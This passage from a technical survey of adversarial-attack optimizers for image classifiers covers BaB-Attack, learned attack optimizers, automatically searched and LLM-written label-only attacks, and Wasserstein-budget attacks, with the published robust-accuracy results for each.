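This is unusually clean evidence that PGD can miss errors even when run very thoroughly. Zhang and colleagues also tried continuing PGD from the near misses, but it didn't help. The errors are rare, however, and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.32 percentage points, which is small compared with the differences between ordinary PGD settings in earlier sections.

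The true number of missed errors could be larger, because 3,112 hard cases remain unsettled. On network A, the earlier attacks missed between 20 and 47 errors, so their estimate of robust accuracy was at most 0.47 points too high. On network F, they missed between 26 and 1,207, and the true robust accuracy could be from 9.0% to 20.8%. (The paper describes F as adversarially trained in the main text but as ordinarily trained in the appendix.) The range on F is wide mostly because the verifier could prove little there, so it is weak evidence about how good the attacks were.

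Much of BaB-Attack's success depends on PGD's near misses. On network B, the beam search found adversarial examples for four images when it chose branches at random and for six when the verifier guided it. Fixing the units on which near misses agree raised the guided search's total to ten. Adding the local search instead raised it from six to 31, and all the parts together reached 32. BaB-Attack is therefore best used as a last stage after gradient attacks, as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

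### Smaller changes than AutoAttack's

Another search over patterns, described in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022), found errors that AutoAttack missed on more than half of the images tested. It starts from a relaxed version of the network, in which a unit's output may be somewhat higher than its true value. The relaxed problem is a linear program that is easy to solve, but its solutions may not match the values the network computes for any real image.

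In the one-pixel example, the unit's true output at u = 0 is zero, but the relaxation allows anything up to 0.03. An output of 0.03 would give a margin of 0.01, which looks like an error but isn't one. Wu and colleagues measure how far each unit is from behaving correctly. This distance is a for a unit that should be off and a − z for one that should be on. They try to reduce the sum of these distances over all units to zero, at which point the adversarial example is real.

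For a given pattern, minimizing this sum is again a linear program. The search solves it, flips the state of one random unit and solves it again. It always accepts a flip that lowers the sum and sometimes accepts one that raises it, which helps it escape local minima. With the unit off in the example, the smallest sum compatible with an error is 0.015. Turning the unit on brings the sum to zero, so the search has found the error that PGD missed.

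Wu and colleagues used AutoAttack to find the smallest L∞ change they could for 40 images on each of three MNIST networks, which have 512 to 1,536 ReLU units. They then lowered the allowed change by 2% at a time and searched for an error within it, until they could prove that none existed or 30 minutes had passed. They found a smaller change in 53.3% of the 120 cases. The average reduction was 26.3% and the largest was 58%.

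These gains look much bigger than BaB-Attack's, partly because the two experiments measure different things. BaB-Attack's test used one budget for every image, so a smaller change counted as a new error only if it fit within that budget. PGD had also already failed on the test's hard cases with far more restarts than AutoAttack uses.

### From thousands of units to millions

The networks in the BaB-Attack test have at most roughly 6,000 hidden units. Zhang and colleagues say their method is meant for models whose robustness must be known precisely, not for vision models too large for verifiers to handle. Better verifiers may make larger models feasible, since tighter bounds let the beam search discard more branches. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) cites two verification methods, from 2024 and 2025, that speed up branch and bound.

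The best direct evidence on a large network comes from the region attack of Croce and colleagues, which they tested on a CIFAR-10 ResNet with 2.9 million units. At every budget, robust accuracy under this attack was within three points of robust accuracy under PGD with 1,000 restarts, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. But they tested only 100 images, so each image counts for a full point, and a gap as small as the 0.01 to 0.32 points on the small networks would not show up.

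Yu and Gao (2024), in *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks*, replace each unit's on-off state with a gate that can be partly open, then run gradient descent on the image and the gates together instead of solving regions exactly. A penalty pulls the gates toward the states the image actually produces. In the example, this allows the attack to detect that switching the unit on would help while the pixel is still on the other side of the kink.

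On an adversarially trained MNIST model with a budget of 0.2, this attack succeeded on 27.93% of images and PGD on 4.92%. The two were about equal on normally trained models. Yu and Gao ran PGD until it converged, but compared their attack only with PGD and FGSM, both using cross-entropy, and they mention no random restarts. PGD with restarts or a margin loss might have found many of the same errors. Each iteration of their attack also took 17 times as long as PGD's on MNIST. For an ImageNet network, they used gates only in the last layer and treated the earlier layers as PGD does, so the search left out most of the network's on-off pattern.

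Many recent models also lack exact linear regions, because they use smooth activation functions, which have no on and off states, or other common operations that are not linear. Croce and colleagues had to replace the ResNet's image normalization with a simpler formula before they could attack the network. On such models, an attacker could still approximate the boundary as flat around the current image, as FAB does, but the approximation would not be guaranteed to be exact anywhere.

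## Can an attack optimizer be learned?

PGD, APGD and ACG use hand-designed update rules, but researchers have also trained small neural networks to choose an attack's steps and used computers to search for whole attack programs. A trained optimizer can save many steps, but when PGD runs for 20 steps or more, the trained optimizer usually lowers robust accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points more than PGD does. Learning has helped black-box attacks more, mainly by reducing the number of queries they need.

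### A small network with a memory for every pixel

Learning to optimize means training one model to solve many similar optimization problems. This approach suits adversarial attacks because the problems differ little. In adversarial training, for instance, the loss function and classifier are the same for every image in a batch.

The optimizer is usually a recurrent network, which keeps a short list of numbers as its memory and updates it at every step. Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, use a very small one. For each pixel value it computes

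hₜ = tanh( U gₜ + W hₜ₋₁ )

δₜ = tanh( V hₜ ).

Here gₜ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that pixel value, hₜ is a memory of ten numbers, and δₜ is the change to the pixel value. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The attack adds the changes to the image and then projects, as PGD does. (The printed equations compute δₜ from the old memory, which would make the first step zero.)

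U, W and V contain 10, 100 and 10 weights, so the optimizer has only 120 parameters. All pixel values share these weights, but each has its own memory.

PGD is nearly a special case of this network. If W is zero and U is very large, tanh(U gₜ) is close to the sign of the derivative, so every step has nearly the same length. With a nonzero W, the memory works like momentum. Suppose the memory is a single number, with U = 5, W = 1 and V = 0.05, and a pixel's derivative is 0.5 at one step and −0.1 at the next. The network moves the pixel by +0.049 and then by +0.023. PGD with a step size of 0.05 would move it by +0.05 and then by −0.05.

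The network can therefore change both the length and the sign of a pixel's step, but it cannot learn to move neighbouring pixels together because its only input is the derivative for one pixel.

To train the optimizer, Xiong and Hsieh run the attack for ten steps and adjust the 120 weights by gradient ascent to increase the sum of the losses after each step. They multiply the loss after step t by t so that later steps count more. They leave out the constant terms that such networks normally have, because a constant would keep changing a pixel even where its gradient is zero.

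### Ten learned steps do most of the work of 100 PGD steps

Xiong and Hsieh trained this optimizer together with a classifier. On each batch, the optimizer's weights moved to raise the loss and the classifier's weights moved to lower it. They then used the optimizer to attack other classifiers, which had trained with PGD. These are the robust accuracies:

| Classifier and training method | PGD, 10 steps | Learned, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
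|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network, standard adversarial training | 94.89% | 94.39% | 94.28% |
| CIFAR-10 VGG-16, standard adversarial training | 42.32% | 41.07% | 40.75% |
| CIFAR-10 VGG-16, TRADES | 48.83% | 48.38% | 48.30% |
| CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet, standard adversarial training | 46.64% | 45.41% | 45.13% |
| CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet, TRADES | 54.28% | 53.00% | 52.68% |

Ten steps of the learned optimizer closed 80% to 85% of the gap between 10 and 100 steps of PGD. With 40 steps, it lowered the first VGG-16's accuracy to 40.70%, 0.05 points lower than 100 steps of PGD did, so it found nearly the same number of errors in fewer steps.

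Better step sizes might explain much of this. PGD used a fixed step of a quarter of the budget. In a separate MNIST experiment, Xiong and Hsieh added a line search to ten-step PGD, which shortens each step until the loss rises enough. This lowered a model's robust accuracy from 87.33% to 86.09% without any learning. The choice of loss also sometimes mattered more than the learned optimizer. On the VGG-16 trained with TRADES, 100 steps on the CW loss lowered robust accuracy to 45.94%, more than two points below the result of any attack in the table.

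Training with the learned optimizer produced somewhat more robust classifiers. Under the strongest attack tested, the VGG-16's accuracy was 42.89% instead of 40.75%, or 47.23% instead of 45.94% with TRADES. The attacks tested each used at most 100 steps and a single loss, so the gains might be smaller under AutoAttack. The learned optimizer roughly doubled the training time, so a fair comparison would give PGD training about twice as many steps.

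### Keeping the learned steps close to PGD

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, designed a learned optimizer to evaluate defenses rather than to train them. It is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with gates that control what the memory keeps. For each pixel value, the network outputs a number between −1 and 1, which the attack multiplies by PGD's step size, so the network can shorten or reverse PGD's steps but cannot lengthen them.

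Training was slower and gave a weaker attack when it started without any guidance. Yang and colleagues therefore added a penalty for departing from PGD, which they call prior-guided refinement. The network's weights maximize

Σ [ L(xₜ) − λ ‖oₜ − sign(∇L(xₜ))‖² ],

summed over the steps, with λ = 0.1. This keeps the network very close to PGD if the penalty adds up over all pixel values, as the formula implies. Halving every step on a CIFAR-10 image would then cost 0.1 × 0.25 × 3,072, or about 77, far more than the attack is likely to gain in loss. The optimizer has more freedom if the code averages over pixels instead.

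Yang and colleagues first trained a separate optimizer for each of four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. The next table compares these optimizers with PGD on the CW loss, using 20 steps for both. It also shows the results of building them into 100-step APGD on the DLR loss. Each model is named after its training method.

| Model | PGD | Learned | APGD | APGD with learned steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
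| HYDRA | 58.73% | 58.57% | 58.47% | 58.37% |
| Pre-Training | 56.77% | 56.63% | 57.44% | 57.15% |
| Overfitting | 54.27% | 54.13% | 54.60% | 54.45% |
| FastAT | 46.69% | 46.54% | 47.18% | 46.85% |

The gain over PGD is very small, about 15 images in 10,000, but it is consistent, since repeated training runs differed by only about 0.01 points.

### Do learned optimizers work on new models?

An adversarial example is a real error no matter how the attacker trained the optimizer, so the attacker can legitimately train it on the model under test. But an optimizer that works only on the models it was trained on needs retraining for every new defense.

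Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack (MAMA) is designed to avoid this by training the optimizer on four defenses at once. In each round, Yang and colleagues make a trial update that improves the optimizer on three of them, then measure how well the updated version attacks the fourth. They then change the original weights to improve both results. This favours updates that also help against a defense that wasn't used to compute them.

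With 20 steps, the results on new models were weak. On the Pre-Training model, PGD left 56.77% accuracy and the optimizer trained on that model left 56.63%. Of the optimizers trained on four other models, the best left 56.84%, slightly worse than PGD. MAMA left 56.74%, which is three more misclassified images than PGD. On FastAT, MAMA matched PGD at 46.69%. Most of the small advantage in the previous table was therefore specific to the training model.

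A larger test on 12 CIFAR-10 models was more favourable. MAMA used 100 steps and 20 restarts, with starting points chosen by Tashiro and colleagues' method to diversify the model's outputs. It lowered robust accuracy 0.03 to 0.40 points further than AutoAttack did on all 12 models, with about a quarter as many forward passes. But most of its lead over PGD came from the starting points. The diverse starting points lowered accuracy by an average of 1.33 points compared with PGD on the CW loss with 20 random starts, and the learned optimizer lowered it by only another 0.12.

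MAMA was trained on four of the 12 models, but the average gain from the learned optimizer was just as large on the other eight. This suggests that it learned something general, perhaps to shorten its steps late in a long run, when steps of a quarter of the budget keep overshooting. Adding APGD's automatic step sizes to MAMA did not improve it further, which fits this explanation. However, the learned steps did improve APGD, which already shortens its own, so they may sometimes improve the direction too. An attack that takes its signs from the current gradient and only its step lengths from the network would separate the two effects.

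### Learning the patches of Square Attack

The gains are larger for Square Attack, the gradient-free attack that tries random coloured squares. *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021) replaced the attack's fixed schedule of square sizes and uniform choice of colours with two small networks. The squares' positions remain random.

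The size network has two inputs, the number of queries so far and a running average of how often recent squares raised the loss. After every query, the attack updates this average as

R ← γR + (1 − γ) r / 0.25,

where r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and γ determines how quickly old results fade. R is therefore around 1 when one square in four succeeds. The trained network shrinks the squares over time, but more slowly while many of them succeed. The colour network keeps a separate average for each of the eight possible colours and turns them into probabilities.

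The attack needs gradients only during training. Yatsura and colleagues trained both networks on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 that they could fully inspect. They adjusted the networks so that each new square raised the loss as much as possible at the next step, because gradients through a run of 1,000 queries would be too noisy. Training made ten passes over 1,000 images, with 1,000 queries per image in each pass, for a total of 10 million queries, all to a model that the attacker owns.

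They then attacked 16 other CIFAR-10 models. On average, the learned attack lowered robust accuracy by 4.29 points more than the better of two hand-designed schedules at 500 queries, 3.87 at 1,000, 1.63 at 2,500 and 0.38 at 5,000, so its benefit is mostly speed. On one of these models, it still left 49.8% accuracy after 5,000 queries, although the model's listed robust accuracy is 43.21%.

A test on another model separates the two networks:

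| Square sizes | Colours | 500 queries | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original schedule | Uniform | 80.6% | 76.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Original schedule | Learned | 81.0% | 76.4% | 69.9% | 67.2% |
| Learned | Uniform | 76.9% | 73.7% | 69.8% | 67.6% |
| Learned | Learned | 76.9% | 73.4% | 69.0% | 67.2% |

The size of the square acts roughly like a step size, and learning it accounts for the whole gain at 500 queries. By 5,000 queries, learning the size no longer helps, and only learning the colours, which affect the direction of the change, still gives a small improvement.

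The networks also worked on other datasets without retraining. On an adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50, the better hand-designed schedule reduced accuracy to 48.1% after 5,000 queries, and the learned attack reduced it to 45.8%. In targeted attacks on an undefended ResNet-50, the original schedule failed on 34.4% of all images and the learned one on 12.1%. On an undefended Inception-v3, however, the original schedule did slightly better in untargeted attacks from 2,500 queries onward. Overfitting to the single training model was much less of a problem than for MAMA, possibly because the networks' inputs are success rates, which mean the same thing on any model.

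### Searching over attack programs

A computer can also search for the attack's formula instead of training a network's weights. *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks* (Fu, Dong and colleagues, 2021) does this for attackers who see only the predicted label. Its system, AutoDA, keeps the usual procedure for such attacks, which starts from a misclassified image, proposes a new point at every query, and moves there if the point is still misclassified and closer to the original image. AutoDA searches only for the formula that generates each new point.

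A candidate program has up to 20 operations, such as adding two vectors or taking their dot product. Fu and colleagues generated about 125 billion random programs and discarded those that ignored one of their inputs or failed to bring the image closer in ten trials. They used a tiny classifier that separates aeroplanes from cars to score the 0.028% that passed. The search took about 100 hours on one graphics card.

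The best program uses ten operations. Written as a formula, it proposes

x′ = x + c (x₀ − x) − s D n, with c = s²‖n‖² + s⟨u, n⟩.

Here x₀ is the original image, x is the current adversarial example, D is the distance between them, and u is the unit vector from x to x₀. The vector n is random noise, and s controls the step size. The second part of c cancels the noise along u. Every proposal therefore moves toward the original by a fraction s²‖n‖² of the remaining distance, and the rest of the noise moves it perpendicular to u.

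For a CIFAR-10 image with s = 0.01, this share is about 31%, and the proposal ends up at 89% of the old distance. For an ImageNet photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, the same s would make the share about 27 times the distance, so the proposal would land far past the original. Fu and colleagues had to lower s to 0.001 on ImageNet. The program otherwise transferred unchanged from the tiny classifier to much larger ones.

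The search mostly rediscovered a known idea. The Boundary Attack, a hand-designed label-only method, also combines a random sideways move with a move toward the original image, and Fu and colleagues note that the programs share a pattern of operations. AutoDA beat the Boundary Attack at every number of queries. It beat Sign-OPT below 5,000 queries but fell slightly behind after that. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with an L2 budget of 1.0 and 20,000 queries, AutoDA succeeded on 57.4% of images and Sign-OPT on 60.3%. The way programs were selected may have contributed to this, since the first round of scoring ran each program for only 100 steps.

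### Programs written by a language model

*L-AutoDA* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) kept the same framework but had a language model, GPT-3.5, write the proposal formula. It used an evolutionary search with 20 generations of ten candidate programs each. GPT-3.5 produced new candidates by combining two programs or altering one, and the search scored each candidate by its average L2 distance after 8,000 queries on each of eight CIFAR-10 images. Scoring 200 candidates takes about 13 million queries, compared with up to 25 billion for AutoDA.

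The winning program is

x′ = x + s (d + d/m) + s (n + s n/m),

where d is x₀ − x and m is the larger of the lengths of d and n. On CIFAR-10, the noise has a length of about 55, so the two terms divided by m change the step by less than 2%. The program is in effect x + s(d + n), a move toward the original plus noise. Unlike in AutoDA's formula, the noise does not shrink as the image gets closer, so s has to shrink instead.

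Guo and colleagues tested the program against an undefended ResNet-18 on 1,000 images and counted an L2 change below 0.5 as a success. The table gives success rates, with mean distances in brackets. HopSkipJump is a label-only attack that estimates the direction of the decision boundary.

| Attack | 2,500 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-AutoDA | 0.0% (1.52) | 0.5% (0.62) | 80.3% (0.34) |
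| Boundary Attack | 14.7% (1.91) | 26.2% (1.09) | 65.5% (0.45) |
| HopSkipJump | 9.2% (2.05) | 16.1% (1.28) | 24.6% (0.90) |

L-AutoDA had the smallest average distance throughout but almost no successes before 5,000 queries. Its distances varied little between images, so nearly all of them fell below the 0.5 limit late and at around the same time. The search scored programs only by their distance after 8,000 queries, so L-AutoDA is probably tuned to that number of queries. An attacker with 5,000 queries would do better with the much older Boundary Attack. Guo and colleagues did not compare their program with AutoDA's, so it is unclear whether the language model improved on the results of random search or only reduced the computation it needed.

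### Combining known attacks automatically

AutoAttack is a fixed, hand-picked combination of attacks. In 2021, Yatsura and colleagues mentioned existing work on automating the choice of attacks. An automated search that only decides which attacks to run and in what order can save computation, but it finds no errors that the individual attacks miss. It could find new errors if it started one attack from the point where another narrowly failed, or if it also chose a loss that suits the particular defense.

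Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, can make such choices more freely. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents that built on more than 30 known methods wrote attacks stronger than any of them, though the targets were language models rather than image classifiers.

For image defenses, the closest test is *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues. An agent receives a paper describing a defense, along with the code, and has to produce images that fool the defense. The first version, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), contains 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The best agents tested in that version broke 21% of the real defenses. By July 2025, an ensemble of agents had broken 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the simplified ones. Claude Opus 4 alone had broken 30% of the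 real defenses and 79% of the simplified ones. Language models have improved a lot since, so current ones would probably score higher.

The gap between results on real and simplified code suggests that much of the difficulty is in understanding and running a defense rather than choosing an optimizer. Some of the defenses had published attacks that the models might have memorised, but giving an agent the attack paper did not raise its success rate significantly. Carlini and colleagues warn that gradient-free optimization alone can break many of the defenses, so an agent can succeed without devising a new attack.

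## Which optimizers work under a Wasserstein budget?

A Wasserstein budget limits how much brightness an attack may move around an image, and how far. PGD and Frank-Wolfe both work well under this budget if they handle the constraint accurately. The first PGD attack built for this budget handled the constraint inaccurately, and it missed errors on more than 80% of the test images when attacking an undefended CIFAR-10 network.

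### The cost of moving brightness

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed this threat model. They treat brightness as a substance that lies on the pixels and scale each image so that its pixel values add up to 1. A transport plan Π is a table whose entry Πᵢⱼ is the amount that moves from pixel i to pixel j, and Cᵢⱼ is the distance between the two pixels. The Wasserstein distance between images x and z is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns x into z:

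W(x, z) = min Σ ΠᵢⱼCᵢⱼ, where row i of Π sums to xᵢ, column j sums to zⱼ, and no entry is negative.

A budget of 0.1 lets an attack move 10% of the brightness by one pixel, or 5% by two pixels. In colour images, brightness can't move between channels.

Take three pixels in a row with the values (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), and compare three changes:

| Changed image | L∞ change | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
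| (0.35, 0.45, 0.20) | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| (0.55, 0.35, 0.25) | 0.05 | None, because the total has changed |

The first change is larger than the second under L∞ but smaller under the Wasserstein distance, because its brightness moves only one pixel. For pixels in a row, the Wasserstein distance can be computed by adding up the absolute differences between the running totals of the two images, a shortcut Levine and Feizi (2019) use to explain their defense in *Wasserstein Smoothing*. For the second change, the running totals go from 0.50 and 0.80 to 0.40 and 0.70, so the distance is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20.

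### Why projection becomes hard

PGD has to find the nearest allowed image after every step. Under an L∞ budget, it can do this by clipping each pixel. Under a Wasserstein budget, even measuring the distance between two images means solving a linear program with one variable for every pair of pixels, or more than a million variables for one channel of a CIFAR-10 image.

Suppose the budget is 0.15 and a PGD step takes the three-pixel image to (0.30, 0.40, 0.30). This moves 0.10 by one pixel and 0.10 by two, for a Wasserstein distance of 0.30. The nearest image within the budget is (0.375, 0.40, 0.225), which keeps all of the one-pixel move and a quarter of the two-pixel move. Halving both moves would also meet the budget, but the result would be farther from the PGD image. Computing the projection therefore requires weighing how much closer each move brings the image to the PGD result against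 how much distance it adds, and in a real image all possible moves have to be weighed together.

### Projected Sinkhorn

Wong and colleagues made this projection fast by solving a slightly different problem. If w is the image after the gradient step, they minimize

½‖w − z‖² + τ Σ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ

over all z and Π that meet the budget. The added term is the negative entropy of the plan, and it favours plans that spread brightness over many destinations. Its weight τ was 1/1000 on MNIST and 1/3000 on CIFAR-10.

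With this term, the best plan has a simple form:

Πᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢ + βⱼ − ψCᵢⱼ − 1), with z = w − τβ.

The numbers α, β and ψ are the variables of the dual problem, an equivalent problem with one variable per constraint. Each pixel has an α and a β, and ψ acts as a price on transport. For 1,024 pixels this leaves 2,049 unknowns. The algorithm repeats three updates until they settle:

1. Set α so that each row of the plan adds up to the original pixel value.
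2. Set β so that each column adds up to the projected pixel value.
3. Raise ψ if the plan costs more than the budget, and lower it if the plan costs less.

These updates extend Sinkhorn's method for scaling the rows and columns of a matrix. To save more computation, the attack uses local transport plans, which move brightness only within a 5-by-5 window around each pixel, so the plan for 1,024 pixels has about 25,600 entries. Any image these plans produce is still valid under the full threat model, but the attack can't move brightness more than two pixels horizontally or vertically.

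On CIFAR-10, each projection took 30 to 40 rounds of about 0.02 seconds each for a batch of 100 images, so the projections in a 400-step attack could take about five minutes. With a budget of 0.1, the attack reduced an undefended ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. A network adversarially trained on the same attack kept 76% accuracy.

### The unused budget

*Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) showed that projected Sinkhorn returns points well inside the allowed ball. The researchers drew two random 400-pixel images that were 0.797 apart and projected one onto balls centered on the other. With a radius of 0.5, the projected image should have been 0.5 from the center, but its distance was between 0.267 and 0.437, depending on τ. With a radius of 1.0, the image was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but projected Sinkhorn moved it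 to between 0.356 and 0.555 from the center.

The entropy term causes this because it favours moves that cancel out. In the three-pixel image, sending 0.05 from the first pixel to the second and 0.05 back uses 0.10 of the budget and changes nothing. Many such exchanges can use up the whole budget while the image hardly changes. They cancel where neighbouring pixels are equally bright and leave a net flow only at edges. Wu and colleagues think this is why the earlier perturbations traced the shapes in the image, a pattern Wong's group had attributed to the Wasserstein distance itself.

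On 100 MNIST images with a budget of 0.5, the original attack's changes had an average Wasserstein distance of only 0.11. Reducing τ helps, but it takes more rounds and eventually causes numerical overflow. Smaller PGD steps, a common fix for a search that overshoots, make the problem worse because every projection pulls the image back toward the original and a small step doesn't move it far enough to compensate.

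### Dual projection

To address this, Wu and colleagues first search over the transport plan Π instead of the image. The attack maximizes the loss of the image the plan produces, subject to the row totals and the budget. The derivative of the loss with respect to Πᵢⱼ equals its derivative with respect to the destination pixel j, so ordinary backpropagation can compute the gradient.

After a gradient step, the plan has become some table G that breaks the constraints. Only the budget links the rows to each other, so the algorithm puts a price ψ on transport and treats each row separately:

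1. Try a value of ψ halfway between a lower and an upper bound.
2. Subtract ψCᵢⱼ from each entry of G, then project each row onto the nonnegative numbers that add up to xᵢ. Sorting the row is enough to do this exactly.
3. Add up the cost of the resulting plan. If it exceeds the budget, ψ becomes the new lower bound, and otherwise the new upper bound.

Each round halves the interval for ψ, and 15 rounds narrow it to less than 0.0001. The method needs no entropy term, so it doesn't favor wasted moves. On the 100 MNIST images, the average distance rose to 0.493, just under the limit of 0.5.

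### Frank-Wolfe with a dual LMO

A Frank-Wolfe attack finds the transport plan that maximizes a linear approximation of the loss, rather than computing a projection. Adding a transport penalty with weight ψ again lets us solve for each row of the plan separately. Each pixel's brightness moves to wherever the gain in loss minus ψ times the distance is largest.

Suppose the derivatives for the three pixels are (0, 0.8, 1) and the budget is 0.15. Moving brightness from the first pixel to the second gains 0.8 per unit of cost, and moving it to the third gains only 0.5, so the best plan moves 0.15 to the second pixel. But the pricing rule can't produce this plan on its own. At any price above 0.8 it moves nothing from the first pixel, and at a price just below 0.8 it moves all 0.50, more than three times the budget. At exactly 0.8 the two choices tie, and rounding error determines the result.

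Wu and colleagues break the tie with a small entropy term, which gives each destination a share proportional to

exp( (gain − ψ · distance) / τ ).

With τ = 0.001, a Lagrange multiplier of 0.8008 makes the first pixel send 30% of its brightness, the required 0.15. The entropy term adds little error here because this problem is a linear program, for which the error shrinks exponentially as τ falls. In projected Sinkhorn, the entropy term is added to ½‖w − z‖², which is nearly zero when w is close to an allowed image, so the entropy term can dominate even when τ is small.

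### Three attacks on the same networks

The table gives the robust accuracy of undefended networks under all three attacks. Without an attack, the networks had 98.89% accuracy on MNIST, 94.76% on CIFAR-10 and 72% on the 100 ImageNet photographs in the test.

| Dataset and budget | Projected Sinkhorn, larger τ | Projected Sinkhorn, smaller τ | PGD, dual projection | Frank-Wolfe, dual LMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
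| MNIST, 0.1 | 96.5% | 95.2% | 63.4% | 67.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 78.0% | 58.2% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| MNIST, 0.5 | 40.1% | Overflow | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 93.0% | 89.9% | 30.3% | 33.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 85.7% | 65.6% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet, 0.001 | 68.0% | 61.2% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| ImageNet, 0.005 | 52.4% | 38.1% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the larger τ is Wong's original setting. The two new attacks differ from each other by at most about four points, but from the original attack by up to 82 points. The choice between PGD and Frank-Wolfe therefore matters much less here than how the attack handles the budget.

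The new routines were also faster. They took 15 rounds per step, compared with 80 to 92 for projected Sinkhorn on MNIST, 33 on CIFAR-10 and 42 or 43 on ImageNet, all with the larger τ. On the main test machine, a round of dual projection was five to seven times faster than a Sinkhorn round on the two smaller datasets and about twice as fast on ImageNet. A round of the dual LMO was two to three times faster than a round of dual projection. With fewer and faster rounds, dual projection was roughly 11 to 15 times faster than projected Sinkhorn per projection on CIFAR-10. On another graphics card, however, a Sinkhorn round was slightly faster than a round of dual projection on ImageNet.

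The two attacks differ in more than the projection. The original attack steps along the sign of the gradient, while PGD with dual projection uses the gradient itself and a step size tuned for each dataset. But the table favors projected Sinkhorn in one respect, because Wu and colleagues let its images contain pixels brighter than 1 and corrected such pixels in the images from their own methods.

### How much the step contributes

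Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, kept a Sinkhorn projection and changed the step. They attacked the networks that Wong's group had adversarially trained, and stated each budget multiplied by the number of pixels. On MNIST, 100 corresponds to a budget of about 0.13. These are the robust accuracies:

| Attack | MNIST, 100 | MNIST, 200 | CIFAR-10, 100 | CIFAR-10, 200 |
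|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 91% | 82% | 81% |
| Larger steps | 88% | 69% | 55% | 23% |
| Larger steps along the gradient | 39% | 8% | 20% | 9% |

Larger steps probably help because they offset the projection's pull toward the original image. Following the gradient instead of its sign helps because all pixels share one budget. The attack should use that budget where the derivatives are largest, but taking the sign discards their magnitudes.

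Accurate projection still seems to make attacks considerably stronger. On what appears to be the same MNIST network, PGD with dual projection reduced accuracy to 1.1% at a budget of 0.1, while Hu's attack reduced it only to 39% at a larger budget of 0.13. Other settings differed too, so the comparison is rough.

### The first robust networks, attacked again

The results undermine the robustness that Wong's group first reported. Wu and colleagues attacked the networks that the group had released, and also trained new ones on their own Frank-Wolfe attack:

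| Network and budget | Projected Sinkhorn | PGD, dual projection | Frank-Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained on projected Sinkhorn, 0.1 | 95.0% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on projected Sinkhorn, 0.005 | 81.5% | 42.2% | 41.2% |
| MNIST, trained on Frank-Wolfe, 0.5 | 90.5% | 59.7% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on Frank-Wolfe, 0.005 | 81.8% | 56.8% | 62.6% |

The 2019 work reported 76% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.1. Under the stronger attacks, the released network fell to about 72% with a budget of only 0.001. The MNIST network did worse than one with no adversarial training, which kept 63.4% accuracy under the same attack and budget. Wu and colleagues suggest that the MNIST network overfitted to the weak attack. The CIFAR-10 network did gain robustness, since the undefended one kept only 3.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.005.

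Training on a stronger attack works much better, but the new figures are also upper bounds on robust accuracy. PGD lowered the accuracy of both Frank-Wolfe-trained networks by six or seven points more than Frank-Wolfe did, so these networks may resist the attack they trained on better than other attacks.

### Brightness, clipping and natural changes

Hu and colleagues also object to the threat model. It scales each image's pixel values to sum to 1, which discards overall brightness, so a dimmed copy is at distance zero from the original. Dividing all pixel values by 30 made the adversarially trained MNIST network misclassify 86% of the test images without using any of the budget. This flaw in the definition doesn't affect the published results, because Wong's attack restored the original brightness at the end. Hu and colleagues add the condition that total brightness must stay the same.

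Moving brightness onto a pixel that is already bright can push it above 1, and the original code clipped such pixels back to 1. Clipping removes brightness from the image and can increase the Wasserstein distance. The original attack often used less than half its budget, so clipping rarely took an image outside the ball. For stronger attacks with the original projection, clipped images exceeded the budget by 50% on average and sometimes by more than 200%. Hu and colleagues therefore built the upper limit on pixel values into the Sinkhorn updates. This raised the running time of an MNIST attack from 34 to 78 minutes, but starting each projection from the previous one's dual variables reduced it to 38 minutes.

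The threat model also promises more than the usual budgets allow. Its appeal is that small shifts and rotations cost little, unlike under Lp distances. But shifting a whole image by one pixel costs about 1, which is 200 times the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.005. Hu and colleagues found that training against their Wasserstein attack rarely helped with shifts, rotations or blur. On MNIST digits rotated by 20 degrees, the robust network had 79.1% accuracy and an ordinary one 91.9%. The clear exception was blur on CIFAR-10, where mild blurring left 69.5% accuracy instead of 35.1%. (The next section covers attacks that search over such changes directly.)

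### Flows between neighbours, and budgets for whole datasets

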